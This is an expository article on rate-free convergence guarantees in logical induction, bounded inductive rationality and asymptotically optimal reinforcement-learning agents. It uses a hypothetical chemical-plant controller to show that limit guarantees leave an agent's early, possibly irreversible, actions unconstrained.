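# What guarantees of convergence in the limit allow an agent to do first

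## What a promise about the limit says, and what it leaves open

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that a learning system's error, or its shortfall from the best possible behaviour, tends to zero as its experience grows without end. Such theorems appear in mathematical logic, statistics, reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a reward signal) and AI safety, where researchers would like to prove, before anyone switches an agent on, that it will behave well. Many of these theorems are rate-free, meaning that they put no bound on how long convergence takes. A rate-free guarantee can be true of a system that behaves very badly for its first thousand steps, or its first million. Whether this matters depends on what the system can do in those steps, and in particular on whether it can do irreparable damage.

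### Agents, environments and value

In the usual setup, an agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, take turns. At step t, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went at that step. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes any history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Formally, an environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives the probabilities of the next percept. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that accompanies software demonstrations of such agents, Aslanides (2016) keeps this setup as general as possible. The next percept may depend on the whole history, and nothing guarantees that the agent can return to an earlier situation.

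The agent does not know which environment it is in, so a guarantee comes with an environment class, the set of environments in which it holds. Anyone who relies on the guarantee assumes that the real environment is in that class. The class can be as small as a handful of coins with different biases. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a far larger one, which contains every deterministic environment that a computer program could compute.

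To compare policies one needs a single number for a stream of rewards that never ends, and a plain sum may be infinite. Discounting solves this by giving the reward at step k a weight, with weights that add up to something finite. In the commonest scheme the weight is γ^k for some γ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, from a given history in a given environment, is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come. Lattimore and Hutter divide that sum by the total weight that remains, so that for the common scheme the value at step t is the expectation of

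(1 − γ)(r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …).

With γ = 0.99, the next 299 steps carry just over 95% of the weight, and the agent is close to indifferent about anything later. Statements about limits depend on the division, because without it the value of every policy would shrink to zero as the weights do, and so would trivially converge to the optimal value. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy could attain from a given history.

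Regret is the total reward an agent has lost, over a stated number of steps, relative to some benchmark policy. A trap is a situation from which no policy can get back to the better part of the environment. Aslanides describes the extreme case, a state with very low reward and no way out. Much of the classical theory of reinforcement learning rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that an agent can always return to any state it has left.

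### One date for each world, or one date for all

Write d_n(μ) for the error at step n in environment μ. For a forecaster this might be the distance between its stated probability and the right one; for an agent, the optimal value minus the value of its own policy. A rate-free guarantee then has this form:

*For every environment μ in the class and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a step N such that d_n(μ) ≤ ε for all n ≥ N.*

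The order of the clauses matters a great deal here. N comes after μ and ε, so it may depend on both, and an agent that needs a thousand steps in one environment and a quadrillion in another satisfies the condition. Moving one clause gives a much stronger statement:

*For every tolerance ε > 0, there is a step N such that, for every environment μ in the class, d_n(μ) ≤ ε for all n ≥ N.*

Now the same N works for every environment in the class. If the theorem also gives a value for N, someone who knows only the class and the tolerance can plan around that step. A uniform rate is a single bound on the error at step n that holds for every environment in the class.

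A simple example of the gap involves no agents. For each whole number K, take the sequence that equals 1 up to step K and 0 afterwards. Every one of these sequences converges to 0; the one with K = 10, for example, equals 0 from step 11 on. But there is no step D by which all of them have reached 0, because the sequence with K = D still equals 1 at that step. At every step, the largest value in the family is therefore 1, even though each sequence eventually drops to 0 and stays there.

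A finite family always has a common date, the latest of the individual ones, but that date can be very late. If K can be anything up to 10^12, the common date is 10^12 + 1, and a theorem that gives no rate would not include even that number.

Aslanides writes that in general environments, one can sensibly compare an agent with the optimal policy only in the limit, because the agent needs time to learn and any finite time chosen for the test would depend on the environment. His point applies to very large classes of environments, and stronger guarantees are possible for narrower ones. Statistical learning theory, for instance, has uniform rates for some of its problems.

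Many guarantees hold "with probability 1", and then N depends on chance in the particular run as well as on the environment. A guarantee with a specific deadline often holds only with high probability. The usual form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, under which the error is at most ε by step T, except with some small probability δ.

The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* shows why the exception is hard to avoid. It describes an imagined agent that learns what people value from what it observes. Presumably some finite string of observations would convince such an agent that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a positive, if absurdly small, probability that they write exactly that string, so nobody can claim that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. The agent could plausibly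 still be safe in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny average over a long run and a competent learner could cope with that, though the post's author concedes that this is hard to justify without a concrete design. The author is willing to accept the cosmic-ray risk. One commenter objected that the title overclaims, because the argument still allows a PAC-type bound, which permits a small probability δ of failure. The commenter thought such a bound should be obtainable at least in restricted environments. This objection seems right, since the cosmic rays rule out a δ of exactly zero, but almost anybody would be satisfied with a δ of one in a trillion.

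### Replacing the first N steps

A tail property is a property of an infinite sequence that still holds after any change to finitely many of its terms. "Converges to 0" is a tail property, and so is "has an average that converges to 0". If the terms lie between 0 and 1, changing the first N of them moves the average of the first n terms by at most N/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. "Never exceeds 0.1" and "contains fewer than twenty 1s" are not tail properties, because changing finitely many terms can make them false.

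Rate-free guarantees are claims about the tail, and for a passive predictor the consequence takes a few lines to prove. A passive predictor, such as a weather forecaster, forecasts each term of a sequence x_1, x_2, x_3, … from the terms before it and has no influence on what comes next. Let f be a passive predictor whose error tends to zero in every environment of some class. Let N be any number and g any other rule, however poor its forecasts. Let h be the predictor that uses g's forecasts for the first N steps and, from step N + 1 onwards, forecasts whatever f would from the full record.

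In any environment in the class, f and h receive the same data, because forecasts do not affect the sequence. Their forecasts are identical after step N, so their error sequences differ in at most N places. If one error sequence converges to zero, the other does too. Thus h succeeds on every run where f succeeds, and if f succeeds with probability 1, so does h. Since this holds for every environment in the class, h has the same guarantee as f.

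The proof doesn't depend on how f works. h doesn't need unusual resources either, since g can be a table of bad forecasts for the first N steps while f processes the data in the background. The only important assumption is that forecasts don't affect the data. An agent's actions may damage the environment during the first N steps, before f takes over, so the argument needs a different form for agents.

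An explicit rate rules out the construction. If a theorem capped the error at 1/n for every n, a foolish g that erred by 1 at step 2 would violate it. But mathematicians often state only that an error is "of order 1/n", which means at most C/n for some unspecified constant C. If errors never exceed 1, this bound still holds after the first N forecasts are replaced, because C can be raised to N if it is smaller, and N/n is at least 1 throughout the first N steps. A theorem can therefore give a rate and still put no limit on the error in the first million steps, if nobody has worked out the constant.

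So no finite record of forecasts can settle whether a predictor converges. If an observer watches N forecasts and all are wrong, the predictor could still be h with a bad enough g, and h converges. If all N are right, the predictor could still be wrong at every later step. This is true however large N is, so the observer has to read the algorithm and check the proof to have grounds for believing that it converges. A long run of good forecasts is still some evidence for an observer who assumes that the predictors people build rarely change their behaviour suddenly, but that inference rests on the assumption, not on the theorem.

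Methods that agree in the limit can differ at the start even without a contrived switch from one rule to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* compares two ways of estimating how often a coin lands heads in the long run. One takes the frequency so far, and the other adds a correction that fades away as tosses accumulate. After a single toss that lands heads, the first estimate is 1 and the second is 0. After eight tosses with three heads, they are 3/8 and 13/32, and in the limit they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts how Wesley Salmon raised this difficulty long ago against Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach had defended projecting observed frequencies on the ground that the method must find the limiting frequency if there is one. Salmon objected that success in the long run puts essentially no constraint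 on what anyone may predict in the short run.

### The plant controller

A hypothetical controller for a chemical plant makes one decision a minute, and its owners retire it after 1,000,000 decisions, a little under two years. One of its available actions opens an emergency vent, and the release does irreversible damage. The controller should open the vent only if a power cut is about to stop the cooling pumps, so it relies on a component that forecasts cuts on the outside grid. Because the plant has no influence over the grid, the component is a passive predictor, and the replacement proof applies to it.

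Suppose two versions of that component contain the same excellent forecaster, backed by the same theorem. The first makes arbitrary guesses for 10 steps before it starts using the forecaster, and the second does so for 10^12 steps. Both satisfy the theorem. The first is unreliable for ten minutes and the second for about 1.9 million years, so when the owners shut the second one down, it is only a millionth of the way to its first sensible forecast. Someone who knows only the theorem cannot tell which version is running the plant.

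Even the early changeover may come too late, since a false alarm in the fourth minute is enough to open the vent. The forecaster's guarantee would still hold afterwards, and its forecasts would keep improving as long as someone supplied grid data, but the plant would no longer have any use for them. Conversely, a component that forecasts perfectly for a million minutes and wrongly ever after fails to converge, but it would have served these owners perfectly.

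Surely no engineer would build the second version, but a well-designed forecaster can also make a late error. Suppose the grid runs without a cut up to some unknown minute K and then fails every minute from then on. A forecaster that starts by predicting "no cut" and then predicts a repeat of whatever happened last makes exactly one mistake, at the first failure. Good design cannot make K known in advance, and if K can be any whole number, there is no date by which the mistake is certain to be over.

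### Four things a user would ask

The grid example shows that when the errors stop is a separate question from how many there are. The repeating forecaster makes one error, but it could come at any step. A component that is wrong only at steps whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) never stops making errors. It makes 1,000 in the controller's million decisions and a million in the first 10^12 steps, but the share of wrong forecasts falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% and tends to zero. The component therefore satisfies a theorem that the average error converges to zero, even though the error at each step does not converge.

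Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for agents that differ in this way. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's own value tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time tends to zero. They note that the weak standard allows infinitely many serious errors, provided the fraction of time spent on them tends to zero. They allow these errors because they believe an agent cannot learn the true environment without making some. They add that a stricter definition could require the number of serious errors in n time steps to grow more slowly than the logarithm of n, whereas theirs requires only that it grow more slowly than n.

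A promise about the limit also leaves open how bad each error is. In a theorem about forecasts, a mistake usually counts the same whether it makes someone carry an umbrella or opens the vent. Suppose that each of the 1,000 errors in the perfect-squares example independently has a one in a thousand chance of opening the vent. The probability that the vent opens at least once in the million decisions is then about 63%, even though the component's error rate is only 0.1%.

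A user would also want to know what the agent's performance is compared with. Suppose the plant earns a reward of 1 for every minute it runs and 0 for every minute after the release, and the vent opens at step 1,000. The controller earns 999. An operator who ran the plant properly from the start would have earned 1,000,000 over the full term, so the controller's regret relative to that operator is 999,001. Asymptotic optimality instead compares the agent with the best value attainable from the history it has actually reached. Every policy earns 0 after the release, so the controller's shortfall is zero from step 1,001 onward.

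Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that, on both of their definitions, an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" state counts as optimal once it is there. They say this problem seems unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, including for PAC algorithms in finite environments. Adding a time bound to the guarantee therefore does not by itself fix the standard the agent is judged against.

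## Logical induction and beliefs that become sound in the limit

A reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics as well as about events such as power cuts. Someone who knows how to compute π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, and only more computing will settle it. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeyed these laws would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a weaker standard and constructed a computer program that meets it. Nearly all of their guarantees concern beliefs in the limit, and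 two of their results show how little these guarantees imply about beliefs on any particular day.

### Betting against a reasoner

On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for every sentence φ of a formal language such as that of arithmetic. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75% and anyone may buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the whole sequence of prices a market, which a program must be able to compute. A second program, the deductive process, keeps a growing list of proven sentences. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

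A trader is a rule that turns the day's number and the price history into buy and sell orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that it can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, it would profit at every price, and no price would be stable. If its orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

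A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. On any day, there is one possible value for each way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with those proven so far. For example, if a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than about t/2 dollars, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on.

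A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the list contains "φ or ψ", and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, presents the criterion as a weakening of the classical "Dutch book" argument, on which a rational reasoner never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose. The classical version is too strict for a real reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat the reasoner by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know.

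### What the criterion guarantees about theorems

It is easy to build a reasoner whose price for every theorem ends up at 1. It can price everything at 0 and change a sentence's price to 1 when the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a reasoner that recognises patterns among theorems long before anyone could prove them one by one. Their provability induction theorem covers any sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that a program can write down efficiently. For every such sequence,

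P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

The relevant price is that of the nth theorem on day n, when the theorem's proof may be far too long for the deductive process to have reached. "Logical Induction" gives the example of a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Each single case can be proved by running the program. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor gives the nth case a price near 1 by day n, however long the run would take.

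To prove this, suppose P_n(φ_n) fell below 1 − ε infinitely often. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share of φ_n, hold it until φ_n was proved, and then repeat. It would gain at least ε each time and never have more than $1 at risk, so it would exploit the market, which the criterion forbids.

This argument works only if the trader finds infinitely many underpriced theorems. A trader that finds a trillion and then no more makes a large but finite profit, so the value of its holdings is bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the inductor as learning "in a timely manner". The learning is timely relative to the length of the proofs, but their definition sets no rate of convergence, and they note that convergence may take a very long time.

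### Ruining the first 10^12 days

A prefix is the first N steps of an infinite run, for some finite N. Theorem 4.6.1 of *Logical Induction*, called closure under finite perturbations, shows that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Changing the prices in a prefix therefore doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor remains one if every price on the 23rd day is set to 0.

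The proof is close to the replacement argument for passive forecasters, with one complication. The deductive process does not depend on prices, but traders' orders can, and an order on day 1,000,000 may still depend on a price from day 1. Suppose a trader exploits the first market, and let N be a day from which the two markets agree. Garrabrant and colleagues build a second trader for the altered market by copying the first and replacing each reference to a price from before day N with the price from the original market. This takes only finitely many constants, so the copy is still efficiently computable. From day N on, it places the same orders at the same prices as the original trader. The two traders' net worths can therefore differ only because of what happened before day N, and that difference has a fixed bound. Since the first trader's net worth is bounded below and unbounded above,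 the second's is too, so the second trader exploits the altered market.

Any logical inductor can be given an absurd start by replacing its prices for the first 10^12 days with 1 for "1 + 1 = 3" and 0 for every other sentence. From the next day on, the market uses the original prices. The new market is still a logical inductor, so every theorem about logical inductors holds for it. A trader that buys one free share in "1 + 1 = 2" every day makes up to a trillion dollars before the original prices return. A trader that buys more shares would make more, but its profit from this period would still be finite, because it can place only finitely many orders of finite size in that time.

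Suppose a plant's pressure simulation takes much longer than a minute to run. Each minute, the controller checks an inductor's price for the sentence "the simulation on input n stays below the safe limit" and opens the vent if the price is under 50 cents. Suppose all these sentences are true and provable. They form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so their prices tend to $1. But with the altered inductor and one market day per minute, the controller still opens the vent in the first minute.

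The theorem also covers changes that improve a prefix. Someone could overwrite the first million days of a bad start with a price of 1 for every sentence on the deductive list and 0 for its negation, and the result would still be a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* uses the theorem to prove that a logical inductor can take on a new axiom and remain a logical inductor. The proof needs certain prices to stay above some positive number, and because only finitely many fail to, it changes those.

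### Why no computable deadline can cover every theorem

Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* rules out one natural way of adding a deadline to the criterion. Suppose a function f takes any sentence φ and any tolerance ε and returns a day such that, if φ is provable, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. Then no program can compute f. This holds for every logical inductor over a theory rich enough to represent computable functions.

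The proof shows that such a program would decide which sentences are provable. Given a sentence φ, run two searches in parallel:

- Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
- Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If such a pair turns up, answer "not provable".

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and, because f is correct, the second never does. If φ is not provable, the first search runs forever, so the second must succeed. To show that it does, the proof uses another property of logical inductors, called non-dogmatism, which is that the price of a sentence without a proof tends to a limit strictly less than 1.

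"Logical Induction" also explains why the price of a sentence φ that has no disproof cannot fall to 0. If it did, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price was below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it was below 1/4, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar, and since φ might be true, their possible value would be unlimited too.

So the price of an unprovable φ eventually stays below 1 − 1/b for some b, and the second search finds a suitable day. One of the two searches always stops with the right answer. But no program can decide provability in a theory of this kind, so f is not computable. For example, if the theory proves only truths about whole numbers, applying the procedure to φ = "program M halts" would solve the halting problem. That would mean determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved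 no program can do.

This result is independent of closure under finite perturbations. Closure means that the criterion puts no constraint on any prefix. A property can leave every prefix unconstrained and still have a computable date in each case, as with the sequences that drop from 1 to 0 after step K. Proposition 5.5.1 concerns deadlines for all provable sentences at once, and it is compatible with excellent prices for the first million days. It applies to both the ruined market and the improved one, which assigns a price of 1 to every sentence on the deductive list.

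The proposition also applies only when the function f must return a day for every sentence, including those nobody will ever prove. For a finite set of theorems and a fixed tolerance, a program could print the latest day from a table, although perhaps nobody knows the correct entries.

### What the constructed algorithm adds

The altered inductor meets the logical induction criterion, but nobody would build it. Garrabrant and colleagues also give a specific three-part algorithm, which could in principle perform better early on than the criterion requires.

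The first part puts a trader on a budget by scaling down its orders so that its holdings never fall below −b dollars on any assignment still consistent with the proven list. The second part pools the orders of traders from a list that contains every efficiently computable trader, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the kth trader on a budget of b dollars. On day n, the pool includes only the first n traders. The third part sets the prices by searching for ones at which the pool can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and this step requires traders to be continuous.

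The pool's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Meanwhile its members' weighted losses can never add up to more than $2, because each has a budget. The kth trader's weighted gain can thus be at most 1 + 2 = 3 dollars. Dividing by its weight gives a cap on its actual gain, when it trades on a budget of b:

gain of trader k ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b).

This cap applies on every day, including the early ones, so the algorithm guarantees more than the criterion does. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is on the proven list from the start, and the kth trader buys one share in it every day from day k onwards. The trader cannot lose money, so a budget of $1 never restricts it, and its gain is the sum of 1 − P_n over those days. With b = 1, the cap on that sum is 6 · 2^k. If k = 10, the total underpricing of "1 + 1 = 2" from day 10 onwards can never exceed 6,144. The ruined market exceeds that within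 its first 7,000 days, so the algorithm could not have produced it with this trader as the tenth. Like the total-error bounds for Solomonoff's idealised sequence predictor, the cap limits the total amount of error but not when the errors occur.

But the cap doubles with each place down the list. At k = 17 it is 786,432, which is still below the controller's million decisions. At k = 18 it is 1,572,864, so the price of "1 + 1 = 2" could be 0 for all million decisions. A trader beyond the millionth place does not trade in that time. If the list contains all strings of bits as programs, shortest first, every program of 20 bits or more comes after the 1,048,575 programs with fewer than 20 bits. Hardly any interesting trading strategy fits into fewer than 20 bits, so almost none would trade during the controller's million decisions.

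The construction works with any computable list that includes each efficiently computable trader at least once, so someone could fill the first 10^12 places with a trader that never trades. The third part of the algorithm gives a price other than 0 only to sentences that the pool might trade, so it would price every sentence, including theorems, at 0 for 10^12 days. These prices would be as useless as those in the ruined market, even though nobody had altered the algorithm's output. An engineer could put an important trader first and get a cap of $12 on a budget of $1, but only one trader can be first. The strength of the algorithm's extra guarantee therefore depends on the order of the list, which the existence theorem does not fix.

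Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They write that they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity rather than efficiency, and that the algorithm's running time is not well specified because it depends on the order in which the traders and candidate prices are listed. They expect a trade-off between how much an inductor computes each day and how fast its prices converge, but leave it to others to quantify. Restricting the traders further, for instance to those that run in quadratic time, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research directions, makes the related criticism that the theory does not yet give an effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

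### The same idea applied to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices and takes no actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a counterpart for agents that choose. At each step the agent picks one of finitely many options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory is myopic, which means the agent should learn to pick whichever option gives the highest reward now, regardless of the effect on later decisions.

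The agent is judged against a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within some time limit. At each step, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most 0 in the limit.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis, one of two things holds. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often, or the agent tests it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis's record (rewards received minus rewards promised, added up over the tests) goes to minus infinity along the steps where it promises more.

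In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, a BRIA learns to take the bet when the sure payment is below 1/2 and to refuse it when the payment is above 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues state that it need not do so "out-of-the-box".

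Like the logical induction criterion, their criterion does not depend on any finite prefix of the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent's first N choices and estimates change but, for now, that the later problems and rewards stay the same. Both conditions still hold if they held before. The average overestimation after T steps changes by at most 2N/T, which tends to zero. The number of times a hypothesis outbids the agent changes by at most N, so it stays finite or stays infinite. Leaving out any tests in the first N steps changes a hypothesis's record by at most N, which cannot stop it from going to minus infinity.

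Oesterheld and colleagues also allow an agent's choices to affect which problems it faces later. Like asymptotic optimality, the criterion then applies only to the problems the agent actually meets, so a controller that opens the vent at step 1 can still qualify as a BRIA on the worthless decisions that remain.

Testing creates a further difficulty in the plant. Suppose each minute of normal running gives a reward of 0.9, each minute from the release onwards gives 0, and the vent button is always available. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends opening the vent and always promises a reward of 1. If it outbid the agent only finitely often, the agent's estimates would equal 1 from some step on. The agent's average reward could not exceed 0.9, so it would be overestimating. A BRIA that covers this hypothesis therefore has to test it infinitely often, and the first test opens the vent.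 The definition does not fix when that test happens, so it could come in the first minute or long after the owners have retired the controller.

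## Agents that become optimal in every computable environment

A BRIA considers only the reward for its current choice. An agent that plans ahead may give up reward now to gain more later, and a single bad action may deprive it of all later reward. The standard limit guarantee for such agents is asymptotic optimality, which means that the value the agent achieves converges to the best value still attainable. Some agents provably achieve this in every environment that a computer program could simulate. But the guarantee doesn't constrain the agent's first N steps, however large N is, and if a fatal action stays available, an agent that satisfies the guarantee will usually have to take that action eventually.

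### The two standards as formulas

Let h_t be the history before step t, V*(h_t) the optimal value from there, and V^π(h_t) the value of the agent's policy π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so these values do too. The strong standard of Lattimore and Hutter requires, in every environment of the class,

V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Their weak standard requires this only of the average gap:

(1/n) · Σ_{t=1}^{n} [V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t)] → 0 as n → ∞.

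If the environment or the policy involves chance, the convergence must occur with probability 1.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between the two standards with an agent that pulls a lever with reward 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it pulls one with reward 0. These mistakes become so rare that the average gap tends to zero. But each one creates a gap of at least 1 − γ, the weight of the lost reward, so the agent meets only the weak standard.

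Since h_t includes everything the agent has already done, the benchmark V*(h_t) falls along with the agent's own value when the agent enters a trap, as it did for the controller after the release. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step meets the strong standard.

### Randomised exploration and the agent Inq

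In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, provided the discount weights are computable. A deterministic policy always responds to the same history with the same action. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues presented Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The 2011 proof does not rule this out because Inq chooses some of its actions at random.

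The 2011 proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives 0. A deterministic policy produces a single fixed run in this environment. To meet the strong standard, its value must approach 1/2, so after some step T it can never again play "down" for long stretches. With γ = 0.99, even 29 steps is too long, since those steps carry a quarter of the remaining weight. A second environment is identical up to step T, but after T, playing "down" 29 times in a row makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy behaves as before, so it never finds this reward and its value never exceeds 1/2. A policy that only plays "down" would have a value of about 3/4.

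A policy that randomises can let its probability of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of explorations grows without limit, although it is only about 14 after a million steps. But this schedule would not find the reward in the second environment. Playing "down" 29 times in a row takes 29 separate random choices, which all occur with probability of about 1/t^29. The sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite, so the agent eventually stops completing such stretches.

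An agent that instead commits to finishing each stretch it starts also fails the strong standard, because its value drops every time it starts one. Leike shows that this happens to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. He also proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal "in mean", which requires only that the expected gap tend to zero.

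Inq avoids both problems by tying exploration to what it expects to learn. It starts with a probability for every computable environment, higher for those with shorter programs, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It measures the information in a stretch of experience by how far the probabilities move. For each length m, it finds the m-step plan, or "expedition", from which it expects the most information. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

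min{1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities for all expeditions, including those begun earlier, add up to at most 1. Otherwise Inq takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition, so it never commits to a long one.

Inq's initial probabilities have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its total probability of exploring tends to zero. It always has some chance of completing any expedition that is still expected to yield information, so its predictions about every plan of a fixed length become accurate. An agent that predicts the next m steps accurately and rarely explores acts almost optimally, provided that rewards beyond those m steps matter little. The theorem therefore requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for each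 small share of the total weight, there is one number m such that rewards more than m steps ahead never carry more than that share. Geometric discounting, the γ^k scheme, satisfies this condition. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without bound can meet the strong standard.

No computer can run Inq on the full class of computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter showed that every deterministic computable policy fails even the weak standard, because an environment can contain a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the copy's. According to Cohen and colleagues, a simple modification extends this result to computable policies that randomise.

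Lattimore and Hutter also constructed an agent (again not computable) that meets the weak standard in deterministic environments under geometric discounting. At each step i, with probability 1/i, it begins a burst of about log i steps in which it picks between its two actions by tossing a fair coin. Otherwise it acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that fits its record so far. At step 1 the probability 1/i is 1, so the first action is always a coin toss. If the plant controller were this agent, with the actions "run normally" and "open the vent", it would open the vent in the first minute with probability 1/2. The probability that the vent stays shut for all million decisions is at most

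(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) … (1 − 1/2,000,000),

which is about 0.06%. This bound counts only the first step of each burst.

### Acting arbitrarily for N steps and then starting afresh

The replacement proof for passive predictors does not work for agents, because an agent's first N actions can affect everything that follows. The proof for agents instead starts a good policy from scratch in whatever environment remains after those actions.

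Let π be a strongly asymptotically optimal policy for all computable environments, such as Inq's. Let N be any number and g any rule for choosing actions, however destructive. The restarted agent follows g for N steps, then discards its record of them and follows π as if step N + 1 were step 1.

From then on, π faces a remaining environment μ′, which responds as the original environment μ would if the first N steps came before the later history:

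μ′(percept | later history, action) = μ(percept | first N steps, later history, action).

If a program can compute μ, a program that stores the first N steps as a constant can compute μ′. So μ′ is also computable, and the guarantee for π covers it. In μ′, the gap between the optimal value and π's value tends to zero with probability 1.

Under geometric discounting, the gap at step s of μ′ equals the gap at step N + s of μ, because the weights on successive rewards are the same wherever the counting starts. The gap therefore tends to zero in μ as well. This holds for each of the countably many records that the first N steps could leave, and for every computable μ, so the restarted agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the whole class. The argument also works for the weak standard, because N extra terms change an average over n steps by at most N/n.

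One of the two conditions for this is that the environment remaining after the arbitrary steps must belong to the class, and small classes may not meet it. For example, a class might contain a single environment, in which pressing button A gives a reward of 1 on odd steps, pressing button B gives a reward of 1 on even steps, and every other press gives 0. The policy that alternates A, B, A, B and so on is optimal. But if it starts afresh after one arbitrary step, it presses A on every even step and B on every odd step and gets no reward from then on, because the remaining environment has the buttons swapped and is not in the class. The class of all computable environments always contains the remaining environment.

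The other condition is that, if the discount weights are not geometric, the restarted policy must use the weights from step N + 1 onwards, and its guarantee must hold for them. Inq's guarantee does, because a bounded horizon stays bounded when the starting point moves.

The fresh start is necessary because asymptotic optimality covers only histories that the policy itself produces. If π continued from g's history, its theorem might not apply. Lattimore and Hutter contrast asymptotic optimality with self-optimisation, an older property that they call substantially stronger. Self-optimisation requires the gap to close on every infinite history, however it was produced.

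In the plant, g could open the vent in the first minute and N could be a million, so the owners would retire the controller before π started. Leike likewise concludes that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to optimality in the limit and that "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy".

### Regret against the best policy from the start

Regret relative to the best policy from the start does penalise the release, because that benchmark stays fixed. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by the number of steps, m, tends to zero as m grows.

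In the plant that earns 0.9 a minute, a controller that opens the vent in the first minute violates this standard, because its regret stays at 0.9 per minute. A prefix that does no lasting damage is still allowed, since it adds at most N to the total regret and N/m tends to zero. Whether regret is sublinear therefore depends on the prefix only through the situation in which it leaves the agent.

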